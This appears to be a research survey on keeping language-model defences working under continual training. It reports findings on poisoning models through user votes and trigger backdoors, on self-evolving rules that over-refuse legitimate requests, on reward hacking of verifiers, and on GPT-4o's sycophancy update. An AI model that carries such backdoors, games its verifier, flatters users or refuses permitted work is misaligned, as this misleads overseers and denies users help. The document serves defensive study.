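$$\mathcal{L}+\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}r(x_i).$$

Here $m$ is the number of training images, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $r(x_i)$ is the furthest the current training attack can move the logits of image $x_i$. The penalty doesn't directly limit how far other attacks can move the logits, so experiments have to show whether the benefit carries over to them.

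In the main experiment, the penalty helped a classifier keep most of its accuracy against an earlier attack. The classifier sorted small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection into ten classes. It trained first against an attack that limits the total change to the pixels, then against StAdv, which distorts an image's shapes. Without the penalty, fine-tuning on StAdv alone cut accuracy against the first attack from 69.7% to 45.5%. With the penalty in both stages, accuracy fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%. Even before training on StAdv, the classifier trained with the penalty scored 48.2% against it, compared with 2.1% for the one trained without.

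Two more attacks followed, one that changes every pixel slightly and one that shifts the colours. These were the results after all four:

| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Average accuracy over the four attacks | Accuracy against the worst attack on each image | Total training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune on the newest attack only | 90.4% | 42.3% | 2.5% | 16.1 |
| The same, with the penalty | 90.5% | 46.0% | 19.2% | 27.9 |
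| Fine-tune on a mix of old and new attacks | 86.6% | 54.4% | 29.4% | 15.7 |
| The same, with the penalty | 87.6% | 58.9% | 34.9% | 26.9 |
| Fine-tune on the worst known attack for each image | 83.6% | 57.7% | 36.0% | 26.8 |
| Train from scratch on the worst of all four | 84.3% | 54.2% | 37.4% | 61.1 |

Replaying old attacks improved the worst case more than the penalty did, in little more than half the time. Combining the two was better still. Fine-tuning on the worst known attack for each image gave a slightly better worst case in the same time, but misclassified more unaltered images. Training from scratch gave the best worst case but took more than twice as long. It also beat fine-tuning on the two other image collections. Dai and colleagues leave open which approach is better in general.

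Much of this may not carry over to language models. An altered photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so training should always pull the classifier's scores back towards those for the original. The same idea suits prompt injection, because the model should summarise a web page the same way whether or not somebody has hidden an instruction in it. It suits jailbreaks less well, because a story that hides a request for the answer needs different treatment from an ordinary story. Training the tutor to reply similarly to both would be a mistake.

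A computer can search for the most damaging alteration of an image within fixed limits, but nobody can set such limits on how a plea can be reworded. In these experiments, replaying an old attack means running its algorithm again on the current classifier. The closest equivalent for a language model is to keep old attackers as well as their messages, so that they can attack the current model. Training must also preserve a language model's many skills, rather than the single skill of a classifier.

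### Updates that have nothing to do with attacks

Developers also update deployed models to make them more useful, and this can weaken their defences too. For example, the tutor's developer might fine-tune it on maths problems. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of update on Llama 2 7B in *Unforgotten Safety*. They first trained the model on 10,000 examples, half of them harmful requests paired with refusals and half harmless requests that look dangerous. They then fine-tuned it on harmless data for one of three tasks. The attack success rate on three fixed collections of harmful requests was 66.0% after fine-tuning on 5,000 school maths problems, 46.4% after programming tasks, and 6.2% after training to judge whether film reviews were positive.

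Llama 2 is an old model, and companies probably train commercial models more thoroughly to refuse harmful requests. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models that their developers had already trained for safety, and found a smaller effect. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 3,000 harmless instructions and answers from a public dataset. When they chose these examples at random, the attack success rate on a standard set of harmful requests rose from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

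The damage depended on which examples they chose. Examples with the largest gradients, meaning those that would change the model most, raised the rates to 18.4% and 15.1%. Examples with middling gradients raised them to only 5.8% and 4.9%. Many of the large-gradient examples had very short answers, which clashed with the models' tendency to answer at length. A developer can therefore reduce the damage by leaving out large-gradient examples, without collecting any safety data. Bach and colleagues found that limiting the size of each gradient was not enough.

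Researchers explain this fragility in several ways. Bach and colleagues favour "elasticity", the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return to the behaviour it learned in pretraining, which used far more data than its safety training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also cites evidence that safety training mostly affects the first few words of a reply and a small share of the weights. If a model's refusals depend on so little, an unrelated update could easily disturb them. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers weakened a model's safety with harmless examples that resembled harmful data in the model's internal representations or gradients.

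A model can stop refusing without forgetting that it should refuse. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that after harmless training in step-by-step reasoning, models often still recognised a harmful request but then came up with a justification for helping. A small amount of safety training could restore the refusals. Given these findings, an operator should test the defences after every update to the weights, including updates meant only to improve the tutor's algebra. The tests in these studies used fixed requests, so they may miss weaknesses that an adaptive attacker would find.

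### What protects old defences

Developers have five main remedies:

| Remedy | How it protects old behaviour | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Mixes old examples into the new training data | Storing or regenerating old examples and training on them again |
| Retraining the original model | Trains the same starting model on all attacks so far | A training set that grows every round |
| Penalising movement | Adds a charge for changing important weights or earlier outputs | Extra calculation, and often slower learning |
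| Low-rank adapter | Limits the change to a small set of added weights | Less room for new learning |
| On-policy training | Trains the model on its own replies, which tends to keep changes small | Generating replies during training |

Alssum and colleagues compared replay with two kinds of penalty, using the same safety-trained Llama 2:

| Method | Attack success rate after maths training | Maths score | Attack success rate after code training | Code score |
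|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Penalty on changes to important weights | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| Penalty on changes to internal representations | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Replay of safety examples | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |

The first penalty, elastic weight consolidation, adds

$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{safe}})^2$$

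to the loss. $F_i$ estimates how much the old behaviour depends on weight $i$, and $\theta_i^{\text{safe}}$ is that weight's value before the update. It did badly in both respects, allowing nearly half the attacks after maths training and cutting the code score by more than half. A weight that matters for refusing may also matter for programming, and the penalty can't protect one use without restricting the other. The second penalty leaves the weights free to move as long as the model's internal representation of each new training example stays close to the old one.

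The replay method stored only 250 safety examples for the maths training, along with the safe model's logits for them. It preserved the model's refusals best and lowered the maths test score by about three points. But every stored example was a refusal. In a version of the experiment where a tenth of the maths data was harmful, the replay model refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked dangerous, compared with 3.0% for the model with the penalty on internal representations and 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. A developer who replays old attacks should therefore replay legitimate requests too.

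A small amount of replay can prevent most forgetting. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 7B on a sequence of tasks. Without replay, the model's scores on earlier tasks fell by an average of 13.93 points. Replaying the model's own answers to 10% of the old examples reduced the drop to 0.65 points, and replaying 1% reduced it to 2.29. However, these were ordinary tasks rather than defences against attacks, and an average can hide one old attack that has become effective again.

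A developer with thousands of stored attacks must decide which to replay. *DACE* (2026) keeps a record for each one of how often it has succeeded ($s$) and failed ($f$), and estimates its threat as

$$\hat p=\frac{1+s}{2+s+f}.$$

An attack that succeeded in three of four trials gets an estimated success rate of 0.67, one that failed in all eight trials gets 0.10, and an untested one gets 0.50. To choose which attacks to replay, the system draws a random value around each estimate and takes the highest draws, so it sometimes rechecks an attack that seemed harmless. It also reduces the counts of past successes and failures over time, because a result against an old version of the model is weak evidence about the current one.

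Marek and colleagues let a language model generate its own replay data, which helps when nobody has kept the original data. A small Llama model learned a hardware programming language with almost no loss on tests of science and general knowledge when they penalised changes in its predictions on this generated text. This method would probably protect the tutor's general abilities better than its defences, because text that a model writes without a prompt resembles its pretraining data. That data would rarely include a student pretending to be a teacher.

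A test for forgetting has to include the old attacks, whatever the developer replays in training. *AdaptiveGuard* updated one filter on ten attacks in sequence and concluded that the filter remembered the earlier ones. But the procedure it describes tests each version on the attack it had just learned, which measures learning rather than memory. An attacking model that keeps training can also forget, as *DARWIN* (2026) points out. If it stops using an old attack for that reason, the defence might appear to have succeeded. *DARWIN* keeps its attack strategies in an explicit list instead of in an attacker's weights.

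Retraining the original model each round, as Wang, Qin and colleagues did in their two rounds against a trained attacker, avoids building one update on top of another, but the training set keeps growing. If each round adds one batch of the same size, ten rounds of training on everything so far use $1+2+\dots+10=55$ batches, compared with ten for training on each new batch once. A company that updates twice a year can easily do this, but retraining after every few conversations would be impractical.

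Low-rank adapters take little compute to train, but they don't prevent forgetting, because the added weights affect every reply, including replies to old attacks. Alssum and colleagues changed their models only through adapters, including the one that went along with 66% of attacks after maths training. Marek and colleagues found that, in a model with 205 million weights, an adapter learned less and forgot more than full fine-tuning. They used the same low learning rate for every method, which may not have suited the adapter.

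### Does learning from its own replies protect a model?

The case for on-policy training, in which the model learns from replies its current version has just written, is more contested. In supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, the target replies may be very unlike the model's own. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found that reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better than supervised fine-tuning at similar performance on the new task. They also found that forgetting depends on how far the model's replies to the new task have moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. Many sets of weights can solve a new task, and on-policy reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the original because it mostly raises the probability of good replies the model already gives.

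In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar result with Llama and Qwen models. They attribute the benefit to the on-policy data, not to the KL penalty that developers often add to reinforcement learning. Approximately on-policy data also helped, which is encouraging for a system like CLaaS that learns from replies by slightly older versions of the model.

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) argue that much of this difference comes from how researchers set up the comparison. Researchers usually choose the learning rate that gives the best score on the new task, but that rate may cause severe forgetting. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B to use software tools at two settings. The gentler setting scored only 1.03 points lower on the new task and 9.27 points higher on a set of earlier abilities. In one of the experiments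 from *Retaining by Doing*, supervised fine-tuning at a better setting matched reinforcement learning on the new task and forgot almost nothing.

They then compared supervised fine-tuning with on-policy self-distillation, a close relative of the SDPO method in CLaaS, choosing each method's settings by the sum of its gain on the new task and its change on the old ones. On chemistry questions, supervised fine-tuning gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4 on earlier abilities, while self-distillation gained 37.0 and lost 3.2. Self-distillation was clearly better on law exam questions, gaining 26.7 and losing 5.4, while supervised fine-tuning gained 23.3 and lost 9.9. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of settings, but it could still cause severe forgetting at a high learning rate.

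This matters for defences because two of the nine earlier abilities were resisting jailbreaks and refusing harmful requests. Most of the forgetting was in tasks where the model had to write its own reply, including these two. Checking all nine abilities for every setting would take a lot of compute, but checking only general knowledge, mathematics and refusal led to the same choice of settings as checking all nine, on all three new tasks.

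The CLaaS results suggest little forgetting, but the scenarios were too similar to show whether on-policy training was the reason. CLaaS also used a model that reasons before it answers, and *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) examines ways self-distillation fails in such models.

A low learning rate is a simple way to limit forgetting if the developer has time. Marek and colleagues found that below a certain point, halving the rate doubled the number of training steps without further reducing forgetting. With replay, they could use a high rate and the model still forgot little. A developer who needs to stop an attack before it spreads therefore has good reason to keep replay data ready.

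### When a model becomes harder to train

Conversely, a model can keep its old knowledge but gradually become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. The tutor might need far more training to resist the twentieth new trick than it needed for the second.

Language models, at least small ones, can become slower to learn new material as training continues. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models of 5 million to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not one of the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. At first the larger models learned Vietnamese faster after more cycles, but eventually every model began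 to learn it more slowly. The decline began after the first cycle for the two smallest models and after the seventh for a model with 83 million weights.

They estimate that the decline begins after

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

blocks of five billion tokens, where $P$ is the number of weights outside the model's vocabulary table. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with seven billion weights, the formula gives about nine trillion tokens. One CLaaS update uses 32 replies of at most 8,192 tokens each, so it would take more than 30 million updates to reach that total.

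That comparison is only a rough guide, since the formula extrapolates from much smaller models that were trained to predict text, not to resist attacks. Pretraining may also use up much of the allowance before deployment, because three of the models lost plasticity even when trained on a constant mix of languages. Marek and colleagues describe a related limit. A small model trained on a very large amount of text has little spare capacity, so it can take in new information only by overwriting old information, even with replay.

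None of these experiments tested a defence through hundreds of updates. Retraining the original model each time would avoid any gradual decline, because every version would be one round of training from the same starting point. An operator who keeps updating the same weights could adapt the Vietnamese test. They would train a copy of each new version on a fixed set of attacks excluded from its other training, then check whether the copy needs more steps to learn them than earlier versions did.

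## Can attackers corrupt a defence that learns from them?

Suppose the tutor trains every night on the day's conversations. A student who can't get the answer today can still try to influence what the tutor learns tonight, so attackers can target both the current model and the next one.

In the game that the theory described, the developer alone chose the weights. When live traffic supplies the training data, attackers have a say too. If $C_t$ is what ordinary users contribute between two updates and $P_t$ is what attackers contribute, then

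$$\theta_{t+1}=\mathrm{Train}(\theta_t,\;C_t\cup P_t).$$

Data poisoning means planting examples that will make a model misbehave. A single fine-tune is also vulnerable, but the attacker has to plant the examples before release and can't see the result first. With continual training, the attacker can test each new version and adjust $P_t$.

Learning from live traffic can fail in four ways:

| Failure | What happens to the tutor or its filter |
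|---|---|
| False feedback | Students approve of replies that give the answer away, and the tutor learns to give in |
| Induced over-refusal | The tutor learns to treat some harmless requests as attacks |
| Mislabelled attacks | A detector that trains on its own labels learns to let a new attack through |
| Reward hacking | The tutor finds replies that satisfy the verifier without keeping the rule |

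Mislabelling and reward hacking can happen without any attacker, though an attacker can make both worse.

People often cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from March 2016, as an early case of poisoning. Tay learned from people on Twitter, and Microsoft took it offline after it posted racist and offensive messages. According to The Next Web (2016), Microsoft had added filters and tested the bot with a small group of users, and it blamed a "coordinated attack" that exploited a vulnerability it did not describe. The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets by Tay* (2016) reported that users produced some of the messages by asking Tay to repeat their words. Those messages required no learning, so it's unclear how much users changed what Tay had learned.

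### Votes that change the model for everyone

Many chat services let users mark a reply as good or bad, and some developers train on these votes. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one ordinary user could exploit this to change what a model tells everyone else.

The attacker controls only the prompts and the votes, while the model writes the replies. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes makes a false statement, then votes for that statement and against the correct one. The attack depends on the model making the false statement only some of the time, because the attacker has nothing to vote for if it never does and little left to change if it always does.

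The researchers simulated the votes, mixed them with ordinary feedback and trained Zephyr, an open model with seven billion weights. They then asked it to choose between a true and a false statement, where guessing would pick the false one half the time:

| Subject of the false statement | Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples | Chose the false statement before | Chose it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
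| An invented animal | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 65% |
| Stock-market news | 200 | 1,800 | 34% | 81% |
| Stock-market news | 100 | 10,000 | 34% | 73% |

In the last row, only 1% of the data was poisoned. Hillel and colleagues concluded that success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share. One person could cast a hundred votes in an afternoon. The researchers suggest that the poisoned examples all push the weights in one direction, while ordinary feedback on other subjects pushes them in unrelated directions and so doesn't cancel the effect.

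The attack was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them poisoned, the model still gave its old answers about the animal and the stock market. In a preliminary run where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, 16% of answers were false. Insecure code was easier to induce. With 200 poisoned examples in 2,000, 60% of the model's programs contained the flaw. Hillel and colleagues think it is easier to make a model favour something it already does than to teach it something new. That would make a defence easier to corrupt, because a model that refuses a request often still has the ability to fulfil it.

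Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned examples also matters more than their share of the training data for a stronger attacker who can write whole training examples. They studied backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger phrase. In pretraining, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models with 600 million to 13 billion weights produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were not. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

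They also poisoned a safety fine-tune. Most of the data was harmless, and the rest taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly affected the attack. Without the trigger the model behaved normally, so a developer running the usual tests would conclude that the defence worked.

In a system that keeps learning, small amounts of poisoned data could add up. An attacker who got ten examples into every weekly update would have planted 250 after 25 weeks. If the developer retrains the original model on everything collected so far, all 250 are in one training set. If each update starts from the last version, the clean training in between may weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues saw this happen slowly over at least 1,700 further training steps, at a rate that varied with how they had mixed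 in the poisoned examples. They did not test poison spread over many separate updates.

None of these experiments shows that ordinary votes can teach a model to comply with jailbreaks. Hillel's attacker could only vote, and taught the model false facts and bad code. Souly's attacker did teach harmful replies, but by writing the training data. Votes would not work on CLaaS in its present form, because a program decides whether each reply followed the rules. But Fallah and colleagues want later versions to learn from signals in the environment and from language models acting as judges, which an attacker might be able to influence.

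### Teaching a model to refuse

An attacker may also want the model to refuse harmless requests, for example to censor a subject or sabotage a competitor's product. This kind of attack is easy to miss because the model never produces anything forbidden.

Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025), in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, added refusals on chosen harmless topics, such as lawyers or a political party, to a set of 10,000 fine-tuning examples. With 2% of the data poisoned, Llama 2 7B refused 68% of requests on the chosen topics. With 12% poisoned, it refused about 90% of those requests and only about 2% of requests on other subjects. The researchers argue that refusals are easy to induce because safety training has already taught the model to refuse, so the attack needs only a small change to the weights.

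The 2% is large relative to the genuine safety examples, which made up only 3% of the data. The attacker also had more access than a chat user, because they trained an adapter and published it for others to use.

A defence can learn to over-refuse even from an attack that it has labelled correctly. Noor and Jiang (2026), in *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents*, studied SED, a defence that adds rules rather than changing the model's weights. A language model judges each finished task, and if it finds harm, SED writes a rule to prevent a repeat. In a simulated workplace chat, a hidden instruction caused the agent to add an outsider to a private channel. The judge correctly labelled this harmful, but the resulting rule could be too broad, treating any change of membership as unsafe, whoever asked for it.

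Over ten runs, the agent's success on legitimate requests to add or invite people fell from 50 out of 50 to 18 out of 50, and in a second batch of runs it was 52%. The agent still completed every unrelated task, and the original attack failed in all 60 trials, so an operator tracking only the attack success rate would see a perfect defence. Poisoned episodes after the first did no further damage. The effect faded somewhat with later harmless use, but the rule stayed in memory.

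Noor and Jiang also tried five ways to weaken SED's protection, including forging evidence for the judge and adding a flood of entries to bury a useful rule, but all five failed. They cite a similar pattern in Membrane, another defence that learns from experience. Poisoning 20% of Membrane's data raised the attack success rate only from 2.1% to 2.5%, though it raised wrongful refusals from 10.8% to 15.4%. Agents that learn general skills instead of security rules may be more exposed. *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor* (2026) describes how an attacker could submit tasks that teach such an agent a skill that works normally until a trigger appears.

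The attack on SED works only if the agent first follows the hidden instruction. Three other models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, resisted it, so SED had no harmful episode to learn from. A thorough first round of training therefore also protects the later learning. CLaaS could learn an over-broad lesson in the same way, and it would be harder to find because it would be a change in the weights rather than a written rule that a developer can read and narrow.

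### When the feedback is honest

Feedback can also shift a model's behaviour when nobody means any harm. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and other changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

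The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions. None of the tests required for release measured flattery, and the user trial was unlikely to reveal it because OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' approval and then judged it by that same approval.

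Composer's broken tool calls and needless questions also arose without an attacker. Jackson and colleagues argue that such reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live use than in simulation, because real users notice when the work isn't done, and each failure then serves as a bug report. This works only when users want what the developer wants, which isn't true of the student pleading for the answer.

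### The verifier problem

A defence learns from its verifier's judgements, including the wrong ones. Let $s$ be the probability that a reply really keeps the rule. Let $a$ be the chance that the verifier passes a reply that breaks it, and $b$ the chance that it fails a reply that keeps it. The expected reward is then

$$(1-b)s+a(1-s)=a+(1-a-b)\,s.$$

If both error rates are 10%, the reward still rises with $s$, at 80% of the rate without errors, so random mistakes slow the learning but don't reverse it.

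Attackers make the mistakes less random. Suppose a program checks the tutor's replies for "−1", but a student asks for the answer in words and the tutor writes "minus one". The program misses every violation on requests like hers, so $a$ is 1 and training does nothing to discourage them. If the program also fails a fifth of good hints because they mention −1 as a number to try, $b$ is 0.2, the factor $1-a-b$ becomes −0.2, and training favours giving the answer away. The model could also start writing "minus one" without being asked, which would be reward hacking.

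Guo and colleagues tried to avoid such errors in IH-Challenge by choosing rules that a Python program can check whatever the attacker writes. They tested each program on replies that should pass and replies that should fail, then reviewed it by hand, though they accept that a program may still contain mistakes. They left out jailbreak tasks, which they considered too ambiguous to grade objectively. A program can check whether a reply contains a PIN, but not whether a chemistry explanation gives dangerous help. A language model can try to judge this, but Guo and colleagues warn that models in training tend to exploit such judges.

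The CLaaS experiment achieved its 75.2% defence success rate with nearly error-free grading by IH-Challenge's programs. A system that had to judge harmful content might learn more slowly or learn the wrong thing. SED's released evaluation used a benchmark's answer key to decide which episodes were harmful, but no such key exists in real use. When Noor and Jiang relied on SED's own judge instead, it sometimes marked legitimate actions as harmful because they looked sensitive, and SED wrote restrictive rules even when there was no attack.

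However, GPT-5-Mini-R trained on exactly graded tasks and improved on safety tests that only a language model can score. A developer could therefore train on rules that a program can check and rely on the training to generalise. This suits a single fine-tune better than continual training, because when a new jailbreak draws out dangerous advice, a developer who wants to learn from that conversation has to grade the advice itself. Guo and colleagues suspect that exact grading may be necessary when attacker and defender train together on a large scale, because otherwise both could drift from the real goal.

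### Safeguards and the time they take

Each safeguard for the learning loop has a cost in delay:

| Safeguard | What it does | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Holding updates before release | Leaves time to inspect the data and test the new version | Hours or days in which the new attack still works |
| Limiting each user's influence | Stops one account from supplying enough poison | The wait until several users have met the attack |
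| Trusted test sets | Stop the release of a version that has become worse | The time to run the tests and write new ones |
| Human review of samples | Catches odd examples and odd behaviour | Staff hours for every update |
| Rollback | Restores an earlier version | None before release, but time to notice the problem and switch back |

Testing an update before release can be quick, since Composer's five-hour cycle includes a run through the company's tests. But Composer was not being trained to defend against attackers, and none of these studies measured how much poisoned data developers would catch by holding updates longer.

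The limit on each user's influence should be a number of examples rather than a share of the data, because a small share was enough for an attack to succeed in the experiments. If an attacker needs 100 examples and the operator accepts five per account in each update, the attacker needs 20 accounts to succeed in one update. The limit helps more when accounts are harder to open. It also slows learning from real attacks, since one persistent attacker may supply most examples of a new trick.

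Rejecting unusual contributions may not stop an attacker. Al Mamun and colleagues also tested a setting in which several participants train a shared model and send only their changes to its weights. One malicious participant could make the model refuse requests despite several methods to detect or exclude suspicious changes.

A trusted test set has to come from a source that attackers can't influence, and it has to test for the right thing. General ability hardly changed in Hillel and colleagues' experiments, so a test of general knowledge would have missed the poisoning. Noor and Jiang built a more specific test for SED's rules. When SED proposes a rule, a language model writes eight legitimate requests for the same type of action. If the rule seems likely to block them, or lacks an exception for requests from authorised users, SED has to narrow it within two attempts. The narrower rule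 must still detect the original attack. Of 25 proposed rules, 15 were already narrow enough, SED narrowed nine, and one stayed too broad. The test greatly reduced wrongful refusals but did not eliminate them, and SED still blocked the attack.

An operator who updates weights could do something similar by generating legitimate requests that resemble the latest attacks and withholding any version that refuses more of them than the previous one did. This test would not reveal a backdoor unless it happened to include the trigger.

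Human reviewers can read only a sample. If 100 of 10,100 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 200 at random has about an 86% chance of seeing at least one. If 250 of 100,000 are poisoned, the chance is about 39%. Reading 200 examples at two minutes each takes nearly seven hours, and the reviewer still has to recognise a poisoned example. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) describes poisoned preference data so similar to clean data that it is hard to detect. Reviewers also need the power to stop a release. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the measurements look good.

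Developers can also limit how much a model learns from each batch by stopping training early. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that this made poisoning less effective. Stopping early also saves time, but the model may learn less from the genuine attacks in the batch.

Rollback is the only one of these safeguards that the sources show a company using on a live model after a bad update. By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI had decided that GPT-4o was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. An operator that keeps its updates in adapters could switch back faster. But rollback also restores the weaknesses the update had fixed, and any poisoned examples stay in the stored data until somebody removes them. If a backdoor went unnoticed for months, the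 operator could have to discard every version released since it was introduced.

A developer can also use live traffic to discover attacks without training on the conversations, as OpenAI does for its browser agent. Attackers can still influence which attacks the developer studies, but they no longer supply the replies or the votes. The developer does have to spend time recreating each attack.

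## What must continual training achieve on refusal and compliance?

After each update, a developer has to decide whether the new version should replace the old one. This requires measuring both the refusal rate on harmful requests and the compliance rate on benign ones, because a model that refuses everything scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

Let $r$ be the fraction of harmful requests the model refuses and $c$ the fraction of benign requests it answers, counting every reply that isn't a refusal as an answer. A model that refuses at random with probability $q$ has $r=q$ and $c=1-q$, so $r+c=1$ for any $q$. Training that only makes this model more cautious raises $r$ and lowers $c$ by the same amount. If an update raises $r+c$, the model has become better at telling attacks from legitimate requests, or at least has a better threshold for refusing.

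The sum can still mislead, because it gives both rates equal weight and legitimate requests far outnumber attacks in real traffic.

### A million requests a day

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are attacks and 999,000 are legitimate. A model that refuses 1% of the legitimate requests turns away 9,990 a day. If it refuses 0.1%, it turns away 999, about the same as the number of attacks.

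If an update raises the harmful-request refusal rate from 80% to 90% and lowers the benign compliance rate from 99% to 97%, the sum of the two rates rises from 1.79 to 1.87. But each day the new version stops 100 more attacks and refuses 19,980 more legitimate requests, or about 200 for each additional attack it stops.

If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are attacks, $h$ the rise in the harmful-request refusal rate and $b$ the fall in the benign compliance rate, the update is worth releasing only when

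$$\frac{\text{cost of a breach}}{\text{cost of a needless refusal}}>\frac{(1-\pi)\,b}{\pi h}.$$

The right ratio depends on the service. A student whom the tutor wrongly refuses can reword her question, but a security engineer who gets no help during a break-in may lose time she can't recover.

Small tests can't detect differences of this size. If a model refuses none of $n$ harmless test requests, its true rate of needless refusal could be as high as about $3/n$, with 95% confidence. The XSTest collection has only 250 harmless prompts. If a model refused none of a random sample of that size, its true rate could still be 1.2%, or about 12,000 needless refusals a day on this service. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 harmless requests without a refusal.

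Continual training makes this harder because small losses add up. If each weekly update lowers the benign compliance rate by 0.05 percentage points, a test of a few thousand requests will probably miss the change every time. After 50 updates the loss is 2.5 points, and the service refuses about 25,000 more legitimate requests a day than it did at release. The developer should therefore compare each version with the original release as well as with the previous version.

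After every update, developers need to measure the refusal and compliance rates on both a fixed test and a newly generated one. The fixed test makes versions comparable, but it becomes less informative as developers tune their training to it or its contents leak into the training data. New tests avoid this, but one may be harder than the last. Running earlier versions of the model on the new test shows whether a change in the rates comes from the model or the test.

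### Harmless requests that look harmful

Most legitimate requests don't resemble attacks, so a model can answer nearly all of them and still wrongly refuse people whose work involves dangerous subjects. Scale AI's *Fortress*, a benchmark on national security and public safety, has more than 1,010 adversarial prompts covering weapons, political violence and crime, each paired with a harmless prompt. A panel of language models grades the replies to each prompt against its own rubric. Each tested model gets an average risk score for harmful replies and an over-refusal score for refusing harmless prompts.

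The leaderboard ranks models by the risk score and puts the over-refusal score in brackets. A model that refused everything would rank first, so readers need both numbers. An alternative is to count the pairs in which a model refuses the harmful prompt and answers the harmless one. A model that refuses everything and a model that answers everything both score zero on this measure.

A model's over-refusal rate can be much higher on a test of legitimate requests that resemble attacks than on ordinary traffic. If 1% of legitimate requests resemble attacks, and the model refuses a tenth of these and no other legitimate requests, its over-refusal rate is 10% on the look-alikes and 0.1% overall. Developers should report both rates, since the overall rate could be low even if the service has become nearly useless to chemists, whose legitimate requests may often resemble attacks.

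Training only on attacks can cause this problem even when every label is correct. To see why, imagine that the tutor decides whether to refuse with a simple score,

$$s=w_1x_1+w_2x_2-b,$$

where $x_1$ is 1 if the message asks for a story, $x_2$ is 1 if it asks for the solution, and the tutor refuses when $s$ is above zero. The training set contains attacks that ask for both and ordinary messages that ask for neither. Nothing in these data shows which feature matters, so if the two weights start equal, training raises them equally.

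Suppose both weights reach 4 and $b$ is 3. The attack scores 5, so the tutor refuses it. But the tutor also refuses a student who wants a story about how people invented algebra, because her request scores 1. If the developer adds harmless stories to the training set, the weight on stories might fall to 1 and the weight on asking for the solution might rise to 6, with $b$ at 4. The attack then scores 3 and the harmless story −3, so the tutor still refuses the attack but answers the student.

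A language model has far more than two features, but experiments by Guo et al. and Alssum et al. showed the same effect. Fallah et al. trained their defender only on attacks, so CLaaS's training has the same gap as the first tutor's.

Sangfor's method of generating harmless look-alikes for each new attack suits continual training, because a fixed set may not include the kinds of harmless requests that the next attack will resemble. The developer should keep some of the new look-alikes out of training and test the model on them.

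### What a quick fix is worth

An attack keeps working while the developer generates look-alikes and runs tests. If attackers try a new trick 200 times a day and succeed half the time, they cause 100 breaches a day. Releasing a fix after one day instead of seven would reduce the total from 700 breaches to 100.

The estimate of 600 prevented breaches assumes that attempts arrive at a steady rate. In the online game Tensor Trust, most reuse of successful attacks came on the first day. If four fifths of the week's 1,400 attempts came on the first day, a fix at the end of that day would prevent only 140 breaches. The fix would prevent more than 600 if the trick were still spreading, as happened when jailbreaks moved from forums to websites over several weeks. Attackers may also switch to another trick that works, so some of the breaches would still happen.

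Suppose the developer releases the one-day fix without testing it on harmless requests, and it lowers the benign compliance rate by 0.1 percentage points. A carefully tested version replaces it on day seven. In those six days, the service refuses 5,994 more harmless requests, about ten for each of the 600 breaches prevented. If the rushed fix lowers the rate by a full percentage point, the service refuses 59,940 more, or about 100 per breach prevented.

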